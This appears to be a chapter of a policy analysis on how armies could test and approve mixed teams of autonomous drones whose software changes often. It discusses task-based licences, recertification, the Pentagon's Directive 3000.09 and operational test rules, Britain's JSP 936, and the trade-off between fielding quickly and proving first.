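Suppose the six suppliers each update their drone every 30 days, at evenly staggered times. This is slower than the weekly releases considered earlier, but the team's configuration still changes every $30/6 = 5$ days. If the army tests the whole team for three weeks, the initial configuration is replaced within five days. By the end, at least four of the six types run new software, so the official receives a report on a configuration that is no longer in use.

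With $k$ types that each update every $T$ days, a configuration lasts $T/k$ days. A test of $D$ days can finish before the next release only if

$$D < \frac{T}{k}.$$

For a 21-day test of six types, the time between a supplier's releases, $T$, must exceed 126 days. At exactly 126 days, the approval would expire on the day the test ended. Adding a type raises this minimum, even if the new drone is perfect.

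The army has some ways out, provided that it can influence its suppliers' schedules or agree which updates matter.

| Arrangement | How long a configuration lasts | Share of the time the team flies with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered updates, which units install at once | 5 days | None |
| All six types update together every 30 days, and units install at once | 30 days | 30 per cent |
| All six types update together every 30 days, and units wait for a successful test | 30 days | All of it, with software 21 to 51 days old |
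| Staggered updates, with a new test only after a material change, here one release in ten | 50 days on average between material changes | About 64 per cent |

The third arrangement seems best in theory and resembles what many companies do with office software, but a repair for a security hole would have to wait three weeks, during which the enemy could exploit the hole. If the army lets urgent repairs through early, it will again fly untested combinations, though less often.

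The last arrangement depends on someone correctly judging which changes are material. Contracts between components help, but the stronger brakes in the earlier example led to a collision, and most reviewers would have called that change harmless.

Armies have had little say over suppliers' schedules, but a White House order may change that in the United States. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, requires the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which troops depend "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". If contracts include such a clause, the army could hold the six releases and install them together. It would then have to examine about 73 releases a year for this one team, and someone would again have to define "materially".

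Better records of each change would make that judgement easier. A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used to write or test the software. Reviewers can use this record to see where to look, but not to determine how the change affects another supplier's drone.

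### Earning permission task by task

An approval tied to a mission and its conditions could outlast one tied to a software version. This is part of the appeal of the licence proposed in 2016 by Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Pentagon. They compared it to a driver's licence. A licence for cars does not cover buses or motorcycles, and it rests on evidence such as a course, a road test and the applicant's record. The authority that grants it claims only that this evidence is sufficient for the purpose, not that it proves beyond all doubt that the holder will drive safely.

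A machine's licence would specify the missions, the surroundings and the concept of operations (how people intend to use and supervise the machine). Each permission rests on what Tate and colleagues call dependability cases, which work like the assurance cases described earlier.

The search team might first get a licence to follow fixed corridors over open ground with ten drones. Once the army has evidence that the allocator handles crossings safely, it could add the task of taking over a lost drone's strip. Using thirty drones would need another extension to the licence, and so would searching a town. At each stage the army gets some use from the team while gathering evidence for the next.

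Run-time monitoring keeps the team within its licence. If the licence covers winds of up to 10 metres per second, a wind sensor has to warn the operator or trigger a return when a gust exceeds that. A licence condition is much weaker if nobody can measure it in flight, so "no enemy jamming" is acceptable only if the drones can detect jamming and respond safely.

Learning systems also need periodic recertification because they keep changing after they are licensed. Suppose a drone strayed at most 2.5 metres from its centre line during its licence tests, where the limit was 3 metres. If learning in the field adds a centimetre a day to that maximum, the drone reaches the limit after 50 days. An army that knew this rate could recertify the drone every month. Armies usually won't know the rate in advance, so they would have to start with short intervals and lengthen them as results came in. A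 sudden change, such as a new release, should also trigger early recertification.

Tate and colleagues acknowledged that much of this did not yet exist and that they could not say in advance how to carry out every step. They listed areas for research investment, including testing learning systems after fielding, run-time monitoring with multiple agents, and communication among autonomous systems. A licence for a team needs all three, so the proposal was considerably closer to working for one drone than for thirty.

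The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook includes some of the same ideas, among them task-based certification and post-acceptance testing. It lists task-based certification under the evaluation of data, next to human performance standards, and post-acceptance testing under test strategy, where planners would have to arrange for it before the machine enters service. Together, these methods cover much of what a licence does, because they provide a decision about a particular task and further checks during operations. But a licence also needs an authority that can refuse, suspend or withdraw it, and the guidebook does not specify one because it leaves out organisational roles and responsibilities.

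### Where the comparison with drivers breaks down

A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour and then licenses them to drive almost anywhere for decades. This works because human competence carries over from one task to another. Someone who learned to drive in one town can manage in the next, and will slow down for an overturned lorry even though the test didn't include one. People also tend to notice when a situation is beyond their ability.

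Testers have much less reason to expect this of a machine. A drone that finds people reliably in open fields may miss them on snow, for reasons nobody can predict from its results in the fields. The licence therefore has to divide tasks more finely. Five tasks in four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather make 60 permissions for each type of drone. If each took 300 flights without a failure, enough to put an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure probability, one type would need 18,000 flights. In practice, evidence for one permission will often support another, but the army has to justify this case by case, whereas a driving examiner can assume it.

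The other difference is that drones running the same software share its defects. If one driver in a hundred has a hidden eyesight defect, about 60 of 6,000 licensed drivers will have it. If one software release in a hundred has a comparable defect, a fleet of 6,000 identical drones has a 1% chance of carrying it in every drone and otherwise doesn't carry it at all. The average number of defective machines over many releases is also 60, but an enemy who discovers the defect can use it against the whole fleet in an afternoon.

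Sharing code extends this problem beyond one supplier. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's software instruction directs its organisations to reuse existing software by default and to share code written for them. This saves money, and the worst faults in widely used code have often already been fixed. But it also makes drones from different suppliers more likely to fail together.

Machines have some advantages over human drivers. Copies of a drone can pool their flight records, which drivers cannot do, and a single update can repair every copy. Drunkenness and impatience are also not risks with a drone. Having many copies makes a licence easier to earn, but it also makes a wrongly granted licence more dangerous, because the licence covers every copy.

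A driver's licence is probably the wrong model for approving a team, because nobody licenses particular combinations of drivers. Traffic works because everyone follows the same rules of the road, which act as a contract. The US Navy offers a closer model. Before an aircraft carrier and its escorts deploy, senior officers use a joint exercise to judge whether the group can operate together, even though each ship has already qualified alone. An army could require the same of a mixed drone team. However, the Navy can repeat the exercise for each deployment because its ships change slowly, and an army might not be able to do so for a team that changes every five days.

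### What the American directive on weapons requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention once activated. It does not cover the unarmed search team. If the army armed one of the six types and let it choose its own targets, that type would normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as listed in AGORA.

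The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a modified weapon to get both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside what officials approved before. Less drastic changes need testing but not a new senior review. Testers must check that a change has not weakened critical safety features, partly by rerunning old tests on the new version. A system must also go through testing again if machine learning changes how it operates.

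These rules give adaptation more weight than many civilian ones do, and they usefully measure change from the weapon that officials approved. If reviewers compared each monthly release only with the one before, twelve small changes could add up to a different weapon without any one seeming substantial. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a programme office has some room to decide that its own update does not qualify.

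The modification rule doesn't clearly cover teams. Suppose the army combines an approved attack drone with five unarmed types that find targets for it. The attack drone hasn't been altered, and the unarmed types don't have to be reviewed as weapons. Yet the combination may choose targets in a way that the senior officials never considered. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the linked software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the armed team would need its own review, and a change to an unarmed scout's software might trigger another.

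The directive also has deliberate limits. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon or cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. A research team can therefore build and fly an autonomous swarm without the senior review, which applies once the weapon moves towards formal development.

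All this describes the January 2023 version of the directive, which may change. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. No new text had been found by early December. The update could tighten or loosen the rules on modification. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the Pentagon had earlier ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order implied that the Pentagon would reassess previous restraints. Annual review at least suits a technology that changes this fast, although the drone team would go through about 73 configurations between reviews.

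The same memorandum calls for standard methods of testing and verifying AI for national security, with a deadline in early October 2026. If these methods include a common format for evidence, an integrator could combine reports from six suppliers more easily.

### Operational tests and Britain's rules

In December 2024 the Pentagon published DoD Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Unlike the weapons directive, it applies whether or not the machine can attack anything. Its authority comes through the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees the tests and reports to Congress. For major programmes, the law requires the office to state whether testing was adequate and whether the items actually tested are effective and suitable for combat.

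Because the law refers to what was "actually tested", a report on a team of thirty drones with one set of software versions covers only that configuration, not the next one. Oversight is also organised around acquisition programmes. Cheap drones that an army buys in batches may never reach the spending threshold for a major programme, though the office can choose to oversee smaller ones. A team that a commander assembles from six products may not be a programme at all, in which case nobody is required to submit it for an operational test.

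Britain's nearest counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, so the search team would fall under it even without weapons. It also makes senior people answerable by requiring each organisation within defence to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The aim is to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, including its effects on people, as well as to check that the system works.

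| Rule | Would it apply to the unarmed search team? | What it means for a team | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Senior reviews of autonomous weapons, with new reviews after substantial changes | Whether a new combination of approved systems counts as a new weapon |
| The Pentagon's operational test manual | Yes, if the team comes under operational testing | Judgement of the system in the hands of ordinary units | Who submits a team that is not a programme |
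| JSP 936 | Yes | A named senior officer for AI in each organisation | Which officer decides when the drones come from several organisations |

Naming a senior officer comes closest to settling who approves the whole. If the British army owned all six types, its officer could demand evidence about the team. If two types belonged to the navy and one to an ally, the officers would have to agree among themselves or pass the decision up to a minister. That would be slow, but someone would at least have recognised that a decision was needed.

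### Who is left to apply the rules

Less than six months after the test manual appeared, the office behind it lost about half its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

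Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes adequately. The armed services' own test agencies still run most operational tests, so in that respect the cut is less drastic than it sounds. But those agencies concentrate on their own services' equipment. When army drones and navy boats have to work together, an office above the services is best placed to notice that nobody has tested the combination.

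More recent evidence points to understaffing elsewhere. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed one official from each. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage such monitoring. The division that helps teams apply those guidelines could hire 10 people in 2023, but as of February 2026 it had filled only three of those posts, about one person for every hundred projects.

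Ten officials are too few to give a reliable percentage for the whole department, and some of their projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the guidelines are a memo and not binding rules. Still, periodic recertification cannot work if the people in charge don't know whether anyone will monitor the system in use.

### What the drone competitions of 2026 measured

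While the formal test office shrank, the Pentagon expanded a different kind of testing. Its Drone Dominance Program aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly cheap, single-use attack models. Suppliers compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones. In the second Gauntlet, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). The Pentagon ranked the results for long-range strike and close-quarters fighting, and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the leading suppliers.

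The trial produced useful evidence that a supplier's brochure could not, because soldiers used the drones themselves at a military base and weak products lost sales. All 11 types that the Pentagon tested at long range reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10 kilometres. This suggests progress within a few months, but it does not measure reliability, because a type that reached 15 kilometres only once would count the same as one that did so every time.

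The number of sorties also limits what anyone can conclude about rare failures. Each type flew about 81 sorties on average. Even if all of them had succeeded, the failure probability could still be 3.6 per cent, which would mean more than 200 failures among 6,000 copies of one type. That may be acceptable for a cheap weapon that flies once, as long as the failures don't hurt anyone on its own side.

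None of the reported measures concerns how different types behave together. The 23 types can form 276 kinds of pair, counting each type paired with itself, and the leaderboard ranks types only individually. The army could buy the best drone in each category and still find that they jam each other's radios. The leaderboard is a fair way to choose products, but an integrator would still need to find out whether those products work together.

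Swarm Forge, another Pentagon programme, seems more relevant to that question. The Pentagon's digital and AI office chose 25 companies from 133 submissions for Crucible 2, the programme's second event. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, describes plans for a demonstration with special operations forces in Florida from 22 to 26 June. Some companies would demonstrate products and others would only observe. The stated aim was a rapid route for testing, evaluating and deploying autonomous systems under human oversight.

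The announcement omits the measures of success and the number of machines that would operate together, and the event's value as evidence for a team depends on both. The event is also short. In five days, a single team flying half-hour missions day and night would complete 240, and if none failed, the results would put an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent on the failure probability. A demonstration can still reveal common integration faults, which are worth finding before anybody attempts 2,995 missions.

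### Fielding first or proving first

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run Project Agincourt, argued for speed in a letter of October 2026, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They wrote that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". They added that nobody would declare new systems ready on paper, and that combatant commanders must be able to use them in combat. They also want each theatre of war to build its own mix of machines, which makes military sense but increases the number of configurations that someone has to assure.

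Delay causes harm that test reports rarely include. Suppose soldiers search ten areas a day on foot and lose one soldier in every 500 searches. With the drone team, they would lose one in every 5,000. If the army waits 62 days for the drone team to complete 2,995 missions without a failure, the soldiers make 620 searches on foot, which leads to about 1.1 more deaths on average than if they had used the drones.

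Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the team has a serious flaw, which kills someone in one search in 50, and that the tests would have exposed it safely. If the army fields the team at once and never reacts to the deaths, the flaw kills an average of 0.62 people over the same 62 days. Fielding at once is still the better choice unless the chance of a flaw exceeds 9 per cent.

In reality the army would react, and if it withdraws the team after the first death, a flawed team causes about one death instead of twelve. Fielding is then slightly the better choice even when the team is as likely as not to have a flaw. This is the strongest version of the argument that use yields evidence. Field use also exposes the team to weather, terrain and tired operators that a test range cannot reproduce. Vincent reported that Hegseth drew a related lesson from Ukraine, that armed forces need a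 system that can adapt as quickly as possible, whatever type of drone they use. A team that passed every test against last year's jammer may fail against a newer one.

The calculation assumes that failures appear one at a time, that somebody notices them and that the army can still withdraw the drones. A flaw that only an enemy can trigger violates all these assumptions. The team may have such a flaw even after 620 searches without an accident, as with the interference pattern considered earlier, and the enemy can wait to trigger it until thousands of drones are in the air. Independent attackers have to examine the team for such flaws before the enemy does, and field experience is no substitute for this.

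Field evidence is also only as reliable as the records behind it. A drone that the enemy shoots down and one that crashes because of its own software can look the same to the operator, and the data from both may be lost. Units under fire have more urgent work than filling in reports. If three in ten project officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their systems, a policy of learning from use may depend on information that nobody is collecting.

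The approver's independence matters as well as the timing. A supplier wants to sell, and an official with a target of 200,000 drones wants to meet it, so either may read an ambiguous result too favourably without being dishonest. Acting on bad news also costs more once an army has bought 60,000 drones and trained units around them. Those who want proof first can point to the Patriot system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though it had passed its tests and already been used in a war.

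Requiring full proof before any use is hard to defend for a drone team that changes every five days, because the proof would always concern an earlier version of the team. The requirement also treats all claims alike. An army can reasonably let the drones search a field with 85 per cent coverage while it learns how to reach 90, since soldiers can search the rest on foot. It has less excuse for experimenting with drone separation above a crowd or with the choice of targets.

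The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum offers one way to combine the two positions. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while they complete the longer paperwork. They must also use existing approvals and test results from elsewhere in government to speed up their own approvals. This is close to the 2016 licence, under which permission grows with the evidence, but it applies only to counter-drone equipment.

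The memorandum's rule on repeated reviews is difficult to apply to a mixed team. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports that once a service has reviewed a weapon's safety, it cannot do so again while the configuration and use stay the same, unless a material change brings a new risk. If the army applied this rule to each of the six drones separately, every old review could remain valid while the rest of the team changed, whereas applying it to the whole team would require a new review whenever a release might create a new risk between types of drone. The army would have to state which reading it means and name the person who can ground the whole team when an approval runs out.
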